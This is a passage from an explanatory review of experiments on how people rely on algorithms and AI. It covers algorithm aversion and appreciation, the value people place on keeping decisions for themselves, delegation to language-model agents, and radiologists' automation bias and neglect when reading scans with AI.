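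In two further experiments, people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by about four ranks and the participants by more than eight. Seeing the model perform still made people less willing to use it, but the correlation was only about 0.12 in one experiment and 0.15 in the other. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the second experiment, a repeat with 1,036 people, because some similar studies had given weaker results. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecast.

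People were disappointed partly because they expected too much. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, and it got six right. Watching the model therefore made people's expectations more accurate. Their mistake was to judge the model by its errors without judging themselves by their own.

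### Letting people adjust the forecast

If people reject a model because they know it will err, they may accept it when they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with a new task, in which participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. The researchers told everyone that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose between their own forecasts and the model's, under different limits on how far they could change the model's figures:

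| Experiment | Permitted change | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | None | 32% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 4.7 |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 |
| Online, 816 people | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |

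People chose to use the model almost as often when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten. In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than people who couldn't. They did better because more of them used the model, not because their adjustments improved it.

A third experiment, with 818 people, shows this more directly. In the first round, the researchers assigned each person a method, and people who had to use the model unchanged made smaller errors than people who could change it freely. In the second round, participants chose their own method. The average error was 18.2 percentiles for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts.

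If 47% of people use the unchanged model and the rest use their own forecasts, the average error is about 21.5 percentiles. If permission to adjust the model raises the share of users to 71%, their adjustments could add about two percentiles to the model's error before the group's average error exceeded 21.5. This rough estimate assumes that people who switch to the model would otherwise forecast as badly as those who rejected it.

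People also kept using the model after learning how far off their first forecasts had been. In every group, more than 80% used it in some form in the second round. Among those who had been free to adjust its forecasts, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use them unchanged. But the latter group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not yet learned how poorly they forecast.

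### Control, or a chance to fix mistakes?

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much. People may instead believe they can spot and correct the model's worst errors.

The results with small adjustment limits suggest that people wanted control more than a chance to correct the model. In the online experiment, someone allowed to move each forecast by two percentiles could reduce an average error of 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and both errors earned 20 cents. Someone allowed to move it by ten could reduce the error to 7.5 at best and earn 40 cents. This difference should have mattered to people who chose the model in order to correct it, but the limit hardly affected whether participants chose it. They also used only about half of the adjustment they were allowed.

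But each participant saw only one limit. Someone given a limit of two percentiles had no other limit to compare it with, and may have assumed it was enough to fix an obvious mistake.

Another experiment offered some participants the forecasts of an earlier participant instead of the model's. Permission to adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who used the model's from 46% to 69%, and raised the share who used the person's by a similar amount, from 21% to 41%. Dietvorst and colleagues think this happened because participants expected both sources to err. The result would fit a wish to correct errors, but a wish for control would also produce it. Economists have used a sharper test, asking what people will pay to keep a decision when they know they would decide no better themselves.

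### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people were more willing to take advice from an algorithm than from other people. They asked 202 participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was an average of earlier guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. Participants moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they thought people had. Participants also favoured the algorithm's advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. When the researchers described the attraction experiment to 119 academics, most of them specialists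 in judgement and decision-making, the academics on average predicted the opposite result.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use too little of it. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one person picked at random. They would have been most accurate if they had fully adopted the algorithm's estimate and moved halfway towards the person's. Instead, they moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 24% towards the person's, so they fell further short with the algorithm.

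Logg and colleagues also tested 70 professionals in US national security against 301 lay people. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events, such as whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union before July 2017. The lay people again relied more on the algorithm, while the professionals relied little on any advice. When given the algorithm's advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the lay people did, which Logg and colleagues attribute to the professionals' disregard for the advice.

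The experiment shows that these professionals took less advice, but it is weaker evidence that they should have taken more. The advice gave a 12% chance that sanctions would be imposed over a cyber attack, and they were. On the Brier score, a measure of error from 0 to 2, the advice averaged about 0.68 over the three events. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.5. Three events are too few to judge either the advice or the people who ignored it.

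### How both results can hold

The two teams asked different questions. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly had people choose between a model's judgment and their own, and looked at what happened after people saw the model err. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with another person, and did not show participants any errors.

Logg and colleagues tested the first difference with the airline task. People chose before seeing any forecasts, and 88% preferred the algorithm to another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves. They were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in another participant. Part of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore overconfidence. Similarly, plant operators took over from an automatic controller when their confidence in themselves exceeded their trust in it.

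With those percentages on the left and the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues on the right, the results fit together:

| Alternative to the algorithm | Before seeing it err | After seeing it err |
|---|---|---|
| One's own forecast | 66% choose the algorithm | Fewer choose it, even among those it has beaten |
| Another participant's forecast | 88% choose the algorithm | Fewer choose it |

People may reject an algorithm even if they haven't watched it make errors. In the experiments on adjustment, participants had only read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and 32% to 47% chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts. The tasks differ, so the comparison with 66% is rough.

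Logg and Schlund suggested in 2024 that findings also differ because some studies use hypothetical judgements and others use real ones. This can't explain the conflict here, because both teams rewarded accurate forecasts with money or a chance to win it. The difference may matter more in studies that ask people to imagine being a patient.

### What has held up

Later research doesn't support a general aversion to algorithms. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants in total. According to MIT Sloan, it found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task didn't need tailoring to an individual, as in predicting a product's sales. This may help explain why seeing the model err had a larger effect on forecasts about students than on forecasts about states' airline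 traffic. Participants thought people were better than the model at treating each student individually, but they didn't think this about states.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the human option would be more favourable than one to the AI option about 56% of the time. They argue that the aversion depends on context, is changing quickly and often comes from the way researchers study it. Because the average covers so many products and services, it is weak evidence of what a forecaster does after watching one model fail.

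The narrower result, that seeing the model perform makes people less likely to choose it, has held up better. It appeared in all four experiments in which Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people saw the model perform, across two tasks. Their finding on adjustment also reappeared in a supplementary experiment with a different task. However, their participants were students and online workers, and the researchers named professional forecasters as the group most worth testing next.

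Researchers have recently begun to study whether people adjust forecasts well. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes two such studies. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues (2025) found that warnings and endorsements help people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases, and Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found that people who know something the AI doesn't still weigh its advice naively. Such knowledge is the main reason to let people make large adjustments. A sales manager who knows that a big customer is about to leave should overrule a model that uses only past orders.

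The classic experiments used statistical models and simple averages, so their results may not carry over to language models. Someone who asks a chatbot for a forecast can question or edit the answer, which should make them more willing to use it if the findings on adjustment apply. They also rarely see a record of the chatbot's past errors, so they may never lose confidence in it as Dietvorst's participants did. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that language models are inconsistent in how they favour algorithms or human experts, so forecasters can't settle the matter by asking a chatbot which to believe.

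## What people give up to keep a decision in their own hands

Forecasters accept a model more readily if they can adjust its answers, but this doesn't show whether they want control or expect to fix mistakes. Economists separate these motives by asking people how well they expect each option to turn out, then checking whether they still choose to decide for themselves when they expect that to turn out worse. The expected gain they give up is called the control premium.

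### Reasons to keep a decision

People have many reasons to keep a decision besides liking control. Suppose the bookkeeper can let the AI label a batch of invoices without review. She may know something it doesn't, such as that one supplier bills repairs and new machines under the same heading. A wrong label may bring a fine, while doing the work herself takes only an hour. She has to answer to the tax office for the return. She also learns about a client's business by sorting its invoices, which helps her notice odd ones next year.

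These reasons are instrumental, meaning she keeps control to get something else. If the AI knew everything she knew, and she had nothing to lose or learn by delegating, she would keep the work only if she valued making the decision for its own sake, which economists call its intrinsic value.

Someone who sees her sorting invoices by hand can't tell which of these reasons applies, or whether she overrates her own accuracy. An experiment can rule out most of the alternatives. If both options offer the same prize, a mistake loses the same amount either way. If the task happens once and nobody reviews it, being answerable for the result and wanting to learn can't explain her choice. Researchers still have to measure what she believes about her own chances of success and the other party's.

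### Betting on oneself or on a partner

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured those beliefs with a quiz. Their 2012 working paper describes the design. Each participant had a partner who would take a different quiz of ten logic questions. Participants looked at each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would answer it correctly.

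She learned only then that she would make ten bets. For each, she chose whether to win $20 if she later answered a particular question correctly or if her partner correctly answered one of his. The screen displayed her two earlier estimates but not the questions, so she had no new information to change her mind. If she had given herself a 50% chance and her partner 60%, betting on herself lowered her expected winnings by $2, from $12 to $10.

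She also had a reason to state her estimates honestly. For some participants, the computer picked one question and drew a random percentage. If her estimate was higher than the draw, she won $20 for a correct answer. Otherwise she got a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning $20. If she believed her chance was 50% but claimed 70%, a draw of 60% would leave her betting on the question instead of holding a ticket with better odds.

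The estimates make it possible to separate overconfidence from the wish for control:

| Basis for the bets | Share of bets on oneself |
|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, choosing only for money | 50% |
| Participants' stated beliefs, choosing only for money | 56.3% |
| Actual choices, with the estimates on screen | 59.9% |
| Actual choices by a group that gave no estimates | 64.9% |

The first figure is 50% because each question was equally likely to come up as someone's own or as a partner's. It rises to 56.3% because participants overrated themselves relative to their partners. The further 3.6 points are bets that participants' own estimates can't explain.

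The published abstract gives a larger gap, between 56.4% implied by beliefs and 64.9% in practice. In the working paper, 64.9% is the rate among 22 people who saw the questions but never stated any beliefs, so the published comparison seems to be between one group's choices and other groups' estimates. Owens and colleagues argue that people hold back from paying for control when they can see their own estimates. That is plausible, but nobody measured how confident the 22 were, and they may have been more overconfident than the rest. The 3.6-point gap is smaller, but it compares people's choices with their own estimates.

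Owens and colleagues estimated the price of control by finding the point at which each person stopped betting on herself. If she bet on herself when she was 10 points behind her partner but not when she was 20 behind, they set her limit at 15 points, worth $3. On average, participants gave up between $0.62 and $1.19 per bet, or 8% to 15% of what a bet was worth. The range comes from two ways of treating people who never bet against their own estimates, with the lower figure counting their premium as zero.

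Under that cautious rule, 45 of the 69 people whose choices fitted a consistent limit paid nothing for control. Another 18 gave up about $3 on average, and six paid to avoid control, so an average across all participants describes few of them. People were also less willing to keep control when it cost more. When the two estimates were within ten points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, more than the 53.8% their beliefs implied. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they almost always chose the better bet.

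Some of this premium could come from dislike of the unknown, since people know more about their own abilities than a stranger's. Owens and colleagues tested this by telling one group their partner's score on an earlier quiz, the partner's own estimate and how many previous participants had answered the question correctly. The gap between beliefs and choices in this group shrank to 0.4 points. They attribute this to a few people who repeatedly bet on their partner even when their own estimates favored betting on themselves, and note that the average individual premium was higher than in the other groups. The group had 26 people, too few to rule out that uncertainty about the partner explains part of the premium.

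### Putting a price on the right to decide

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) used a method that doesn't depend on stated beliefs. In the 2013 version, one participant, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can delegate that right to another, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions of the project, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. That person also chooses and pays for a level of effort, which sets the chance of success, so an effort of 60 gives a 60% chance.

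The principal names the lowest effort at which she would delegate the project, and the computer transfers it only if the agent has privately chosen at least that much. Her best strategy is to name the effort at which she would be equally happy to keep the project or hand it over, so she doesn't have to guess how hard the agent will work.

In one of the ten games, a success paid the principal 220 points if she had chosen the version and 190 if the agent had chosen his. A failure paid 100. Her most profitable effort was 60, which cost her 36 points:

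| Who runs the project | Chance of success | Principal's points if it succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, effort 60 | 60% | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| Agent, effort 40 | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| Agent, effort 60 | 60% | 190 | 100 | 154 |

A principal who cares only about average earnings should delegate to any agent whose effort is at least 40. If she requires at least 60, she treats delegating, which earns 154 points on average, as no better than keeping the decision, which earns 136. She therefore gives up 18 points to keep it.

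Average earnings ignore her attitude to risk, however. In the second part of the experiment, the principals therefore saw the same gambles again, without any mention of projects or delegation. For each they stated a certainty equivalent, the sure payment they would find as good as the gamble. Suppose a principal names 125 points for the gamble she faced when she kept control and 145 for the one she faced when she delegated at her minimum effort. She had earlier treated the two as equally good, so the right to decide must have been worth the missing 20 points:

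*value of the decision right = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery*

Across 69 principals, the certainty equivalents of the delegation lotteries were on average 16.7% higher than those of the control lotteries, and 83% of principals placed a positive value on the right to decide. Measured by average earnings, the difference was 7.1%, which is close to the lower figure from the quiz, although the calculations differ between the two experiments.

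When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the value people placed on keeping the decision right also roughly doubled. They valued it more when the principal and agent wanted similar things than when their interests clashed, the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly enjoyed getting their way over an opponent.

Economists still disagree about why people value control over decisions. Ferreira's *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* reports experiments in France and Japan that distinguished between the desires for independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, and only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect. If this holds for AI, the right to veto a system's work may not satisfy people who want to do the work themselves.

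### Formal and real authority

A person can also have the right to decide but little influence on the outcome. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

Suppose a manager must sign every supplier contract. She studies 30 of 100 and signs the other 70 as her buyer recommends. She has formal authority over all 100, but the buyer has real authority over those 70. Similarly, the second officer of the Royal Majesty had the right to change course, but the failed receiver in effect determined where the ship went.

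Keeping formal authority can weaken an agent's incentive to gather information. Bartling and colleagues explain that in Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent has more reason to find out which project is best if nobody can overrule him. A buyer who expects the manager to reverse his choices may stop researching suppliers. This argument for delegating is weaker for an AI system, which has no career or bonus that depends on its research. But the manager's own lack of information matters just as much with an AI as with the buyer. If she approves 70 contracts without reading them, she is still answerable for them, even though she didn't really make the decisions.

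In the quiz, people who kept the decision also did the work, so they had both kinds of authority. With many AI tools, people can put in less effort by letting the system do the work and then approving it.

### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three such arrangements in *Choose Your Agent*. They put 243 online participants into groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. Participants earned a bonus based on how much value they gained, averaging $4.50.

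Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate chose a move and carried it out, and the player couldn't veto it. The same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, provided all three, and players could ignore it on any turn. Afterwards, the players said which kind they would want in a future game.

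| | Would choose it for a future game | Used it for offers in paid play | Change in group earnings against groups without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 54.9% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 43.4% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 48.5% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | – | – |

The last column is in percentage points of the maximum a group could have earned. In an earlier study, groups without AI earned 53.7% of that maximum.

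People's stated preferences suggest a much stronger wish for control than their choices when playing for money do. With no money at stake, more than twice as many people said they would choose the adviser as said they would choose the delegate. But when each offer could affect their bonus, they used the delegate for nearly half of their offers, only about six percentage points less often than the adviser.

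The experiment doesn't isolate a control premium, which is what Zhu and colleagues call the preference for the adviser. They deliberately hid how well the AI played and didn't ask participants how much they expected to earn with it, so people who avoided the delegate may have expected it to trade badly. The gain from the delegate is also uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). So it is unclear how much money, if any, people gave up by keeping control.

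One comment praised the adviser because the player still had "full control". But when players asked the adviser for an offer, they sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time. They kept formal authority over those offers, though the data don't show whether they weighed the advice or just passed it on.

Zhu and colleagues blame the adviser's poor results on players who changed or ignored good advice. Their figures support only part of this explanation. Accepted trades that began with the adviser created 3.20 units of value on average, almost as much as those from the delegate (3.29), so players' edits seem to have done little harm. Trades that players proposed without AI differed more, creating 2.68 units in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Better offers from the delegate may have improved everyone's trading, or stronger players may have chosen to trade by hand in those games.

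People who wanted no AI at all rated their confidence before the games at 3.63 out of 5, lower than those who preferred the adviser (4.19) or the delegate (4.25), so overconfidence doesn't seem to explain their choice. The plant operators, by contrast, took over when they trusted themselves more than the controller. One participant who chose the delegate wrote that they preferred someone else to make the decision, much like the six people in the quiz who paid to avoid control.

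### What people say they would hand over

Surveys cover far more kinds of work than laboratory games, but respondents face no consequences for their answers. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI to imagine an agent that could do a whole task for them. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life, and rated how much of each task they would want the agent to do, from 0 (nothing) to 4 (everything).

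Respondents wanted the agent to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. Average scores were highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Workplace and professional tasks averaged 1.96, and respondents would have handed over the entire task in 11% of those cases.

Trust in the agent was closely linked to what people would delegate. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more delegation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, which comes closest to an intrinsic reason for keeping a task, was associated with only 0.08 points less. A single survey can't show that either attitude caused the preference.

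Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps authority over important steps. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask for approval before booking. But only 8.8% of the 2,156 written answers the researchers sorted explicitly mentioned review, approval or another form of final control. In 66.2% of the answers, respondents asked the AI to help, explain or work alongside them, which could mean anything from joint work to a quick suggestion. Respondents may have taken their right to approve for granted, but the answers alone don't show that they did.

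They also said what they would pay for the imaginary services. The median was $5 a month, or about $9 for workplace tasks, and one person offered a single payment of $200,000. None of them had to pay, so these figures are weak evidence of what anyone would spend, and even weaker evidence of what they would give up to keep a task.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues studied 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. According to Wheeler and colleagues, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

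This gap doesn't measure under-reliance, because the experts judged how much human involvement the technology needed, while a worker may want to stay involved to protect a client, learn the job or remain able to explain the result. The workers' answers may also reflect worries about losing work, which a quiz for $20 doesn't raise. The experts were judging the AI of 2025, and agents can now complete much longer tasks. The same experts might now see less need for human involvement, so the gap could grow even if workers' wishes stayed the same.

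### From students to professionals

The evidence from paid experiments comes from people with little at stake. Owens and colleagues recruited mostly students at the University of Delaware, Bartling and colleagues mostly students in Zurich, and Zhu and colleagues used an online platform. These experiments show that some people will pay to keep control even when it has no practical benefit, but they don't show how common this is among accountants or engineers.

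The amounts were also small. In the project game above, a principal's best prize was worth about 13 Swiss francs, or about 26 when the stakes were doubled. The premium grew in proportion to the stakes over that range, but it may not keep doing so when the decision is worth a year's salary.

In the quiz, people who bet on themselves at worse odds lost their own money. When a salaried accountant keeps work that a system would do better, her employer or client pays for most of the errors and extra hours. People in the quiz kept control mainly when they gave up little money by doing so, so professionals may keep it more often if someone else pays. Owens and colleagues point out that paying for control isn't necessarily a mistake, because the person gets something she values, but that defence is weaker when she is spending a client's money.

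Professionals, however, have many of the practical reasons for keeping control that the experiments removed. Lawyers remain legally liable for what they file, and software developers have their own reasons for keeping certain decisions. Their reluctance to delegate therefore can't be read as a control premium.

In a fairer test, an accountant would estimate the chance that her own label on an invoice is right and the chance that the system's is. She would then choose which label to submit, with the same penalty for an error and the same person answerable either way. If she chose her own label even though she thought it less likely to be right, the difference between the two chances would be a control premium. Because the quiz used a human partner, the test would also need a second group who chose between their own labels and a colleague's, to show whether people give up more accuracy to keep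 a decision from a machine than from another person.

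## Radiologists reading scans with AI

Radiologists have taken part in experiments that resemble their real job of examining a scan and reporting what is wrong with the patient, unlike the students who bet on quiz questions. Two of these experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, radiologists got most scans wrong when the suggestion on the screen was wrong. In the other, they gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of them.

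### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the software showed a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

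| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), resisted the wrong suggestions best. They still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The least experienced were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for more tests.

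If these percentages hold for the last 40 mammograms, the three groups read about 62%, 64% and 71% of them correctly, while the AI's suggestions were correct for 70%. The two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, because they also rejected correct suggestions about a fifth of the time.

The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misjudged anyway. Other experiments have tested readers both with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans each way. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among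 very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but they support the finding that experience protects people from wrong advice.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's answers before and after they saw AI feedback on X-ray images. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, feedback would raise accuracy overall if the AI was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, the threshold would be about 42%.

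### Chest X-rays with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first issued in 2023, studied 227 radiologists as they read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They saw the X-rays in four ways: alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible condition. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

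Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average judgement of five chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its predictions and a radiologist's own judgement would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but on average their answers were no closer to the specialists'. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

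Seeing the AI's predictions didn't change the radiologists' average accuracy because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the chance of a condition close to zero, but less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Extra information can't make a person worse off on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have been making some systematic mistake.

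The choice of standard might also affect such results. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found over-reliance in 15.6% of trials using a dataset's original labels as the standard, but in only 7.8% using an independent standard. The second figure covers only the 27 of 50 images that were unambiguous, so part of the drop may come from leaving out the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern with several other standards, and also when they kept only the cases on which the specialists were clear.

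### How radiologists weigh the AI's prediction

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a hypothetical person who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence. The rule is simplest when written in odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A 50% probability is odds of 1, and a 90% probability is odds of 9.

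The strength of new evidence is its likelihood ratio. If the AI gives a certain score nine times as often to patients with the condition as to patients without it, the score has a likelihood ratio of 9. Under Bayes' rule, a radiologist multiplies her own odds by this ratio. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for people who give either part too much or too little weight:

*odds with the AI = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d*

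A perfect user of evidence has b = 1 and d = 1. If b is larger than d, the radiologist gives the AI's prediction more weight than her own judgement, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation bias. If b is smaller than d, she shows automation neglect. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, using data from the 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without AI. When b is 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 9 has the effect of a ratio of about 1.8.

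Automation neglect can't explain why the AI's predictions sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who only underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. The model therefore includes a second error, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist treats the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, even though the two overlap because both are based on the same X-ray.

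### Counting one shadow twice

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds that a patient has it are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients who have the condition as in those who don't. This raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. She then sees an AI score that is also nine times as common in patients with the condition.

If the AI's score is based only on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence and she should stay at 50%. If she treats the score as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying her odds by nine again and reaching 90%, which is far too high.

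The radiologists in the experiment made both errors at once, which had a less extreme result. With the estimated weights, she would reach about 64% whatever the AI's score really added:

| What the AI's score adds to her own reading | Correct probability | Double counting at full weight | Double counting at the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (likelihood ratio 1) | 50% | 90% | 64% |
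| A little (ratio 2) | 67% | 90% | 64% |
| Entirely new evidence (ratio 9) | 90% | 90% | 64% |

The radiologist is too sure when the AI repeats what she has already seen, and not sure enough when it has found something she missed. Telling her to trust the AI more would correct her underconfidence in the last row but worsen her overconfidence in the first.

Double counting can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose she puts the chance that a patient has the condition at 50% and the AI puts it at 30%. For an X-ray with such a clear shadow, the AI would usually give a higher figure if the condition were present, so its 30% should make her less sure. But 30% is three times the rate among all patients, so if she treats it as a separate opinion, she would move up to about 59% with the estimated weights.

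This matches the effect of the AI's middling predictions, which raised the radiologists' probabilities when they should have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that double counting would move the radiologists' probabilities in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and accuracy did fall in that group. They hadn't preregistered this part of the analysis, but the model with double counting fitted the data much better than the two alternatives they tested. All three models gave the AI's prediction less weight than the radiologist's own view.

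### Giving each case to one reader

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to work out who should decide it: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per case and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition.

Having a radiologist read a scan with AI was rarely the best option. When the AI's probability was close to zero, its help made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still and took none of their time. When its probability was in the middle, radiologists did better without it. Seeing the predictions also made them about 4% slower.

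For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If a missed diagnosis cost enough, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists could combine the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether radiologists can learn to avoid these errors. Participants still made them after studying 50 examples of the AI's output, but the experiment didn't test longer training or feedback on results. An AI that reported only information missing from the radiologist's own reading might also help, though it would need to record that reading first. An assistant that halved reading time would strengthen the case for using one even if accuracy stayed the same. A more accurate AI than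 the 2019 classifier would probably handle more cases without a radiologist.

The calculation also covers only one condition at a time, but an X-ray may show several. If the AI decides about the heart and a radiologist about the lungs, the radiologist still has to open the image, which reduces the saving. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they receive only the difficult ones. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the conclusion holds for generative AI, such as a chatbot that a physician consults about a diagnosis.

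One rule would not suit every radiologist either, because 48% of them did improve with the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and found that the less accurate ones gained more from the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more. A hospital could in principle show predictions only to those who benefit, but the differences in gains were small, at about half a percentage point for a typical difference in calibration. Some of Martin's alternative measures of calibration showed no significant link to the gains.

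### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Dratsch and colleagues found automation bias and Agarwal and colleagues found automation neglect, but they measured different things. Dratsch's team counted how often radiologists were right when the AI's suggestion was right and when it was wrong. Agarwal's team compared how much radiologists changed their assessments with how much the evidence justified. A radiologist can adjust too little on average and still follow many wrong suggestions.

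Suppose a mammogram belongs in one of two categories, and a radiologist believes that the AI is right 11 times out of 12. If she gave its suggestion full weight, she would abandon her own answer for the AI's whenever she was less than 92% sure of it. With the weights from the chest X-ray experiment, she would do so only when she was less than about 67% sure, but below that level she would still follow the AI when it was wrong. This can't explain all the errors that Dratsch and colleagues found, but it removes the contradiction between the two studies.

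The design of the mammogram experiment also encouraged people to follow the suggestions. After ten correct answers in a row, someone who began with no idea of the system's accuracy could reasonably have put it at about 92%. Its accuracy then fell to 70% without warning. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, told radiologists how well the classifier had performed in earlier research.

The errors also differed from those of a real classifier, which tends to struggle with images that are hard to interpret and can give an intermediate probability for them. The planted suggestions weren't based on the image, so some may have been mistakes that a real system would rarely make. A better system would expose people to fewer wrong suggestions, but they might then check less carefully, as the plant operators did when they trusted their equipment. For both reasons, the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% is a poor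 guide to how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice.

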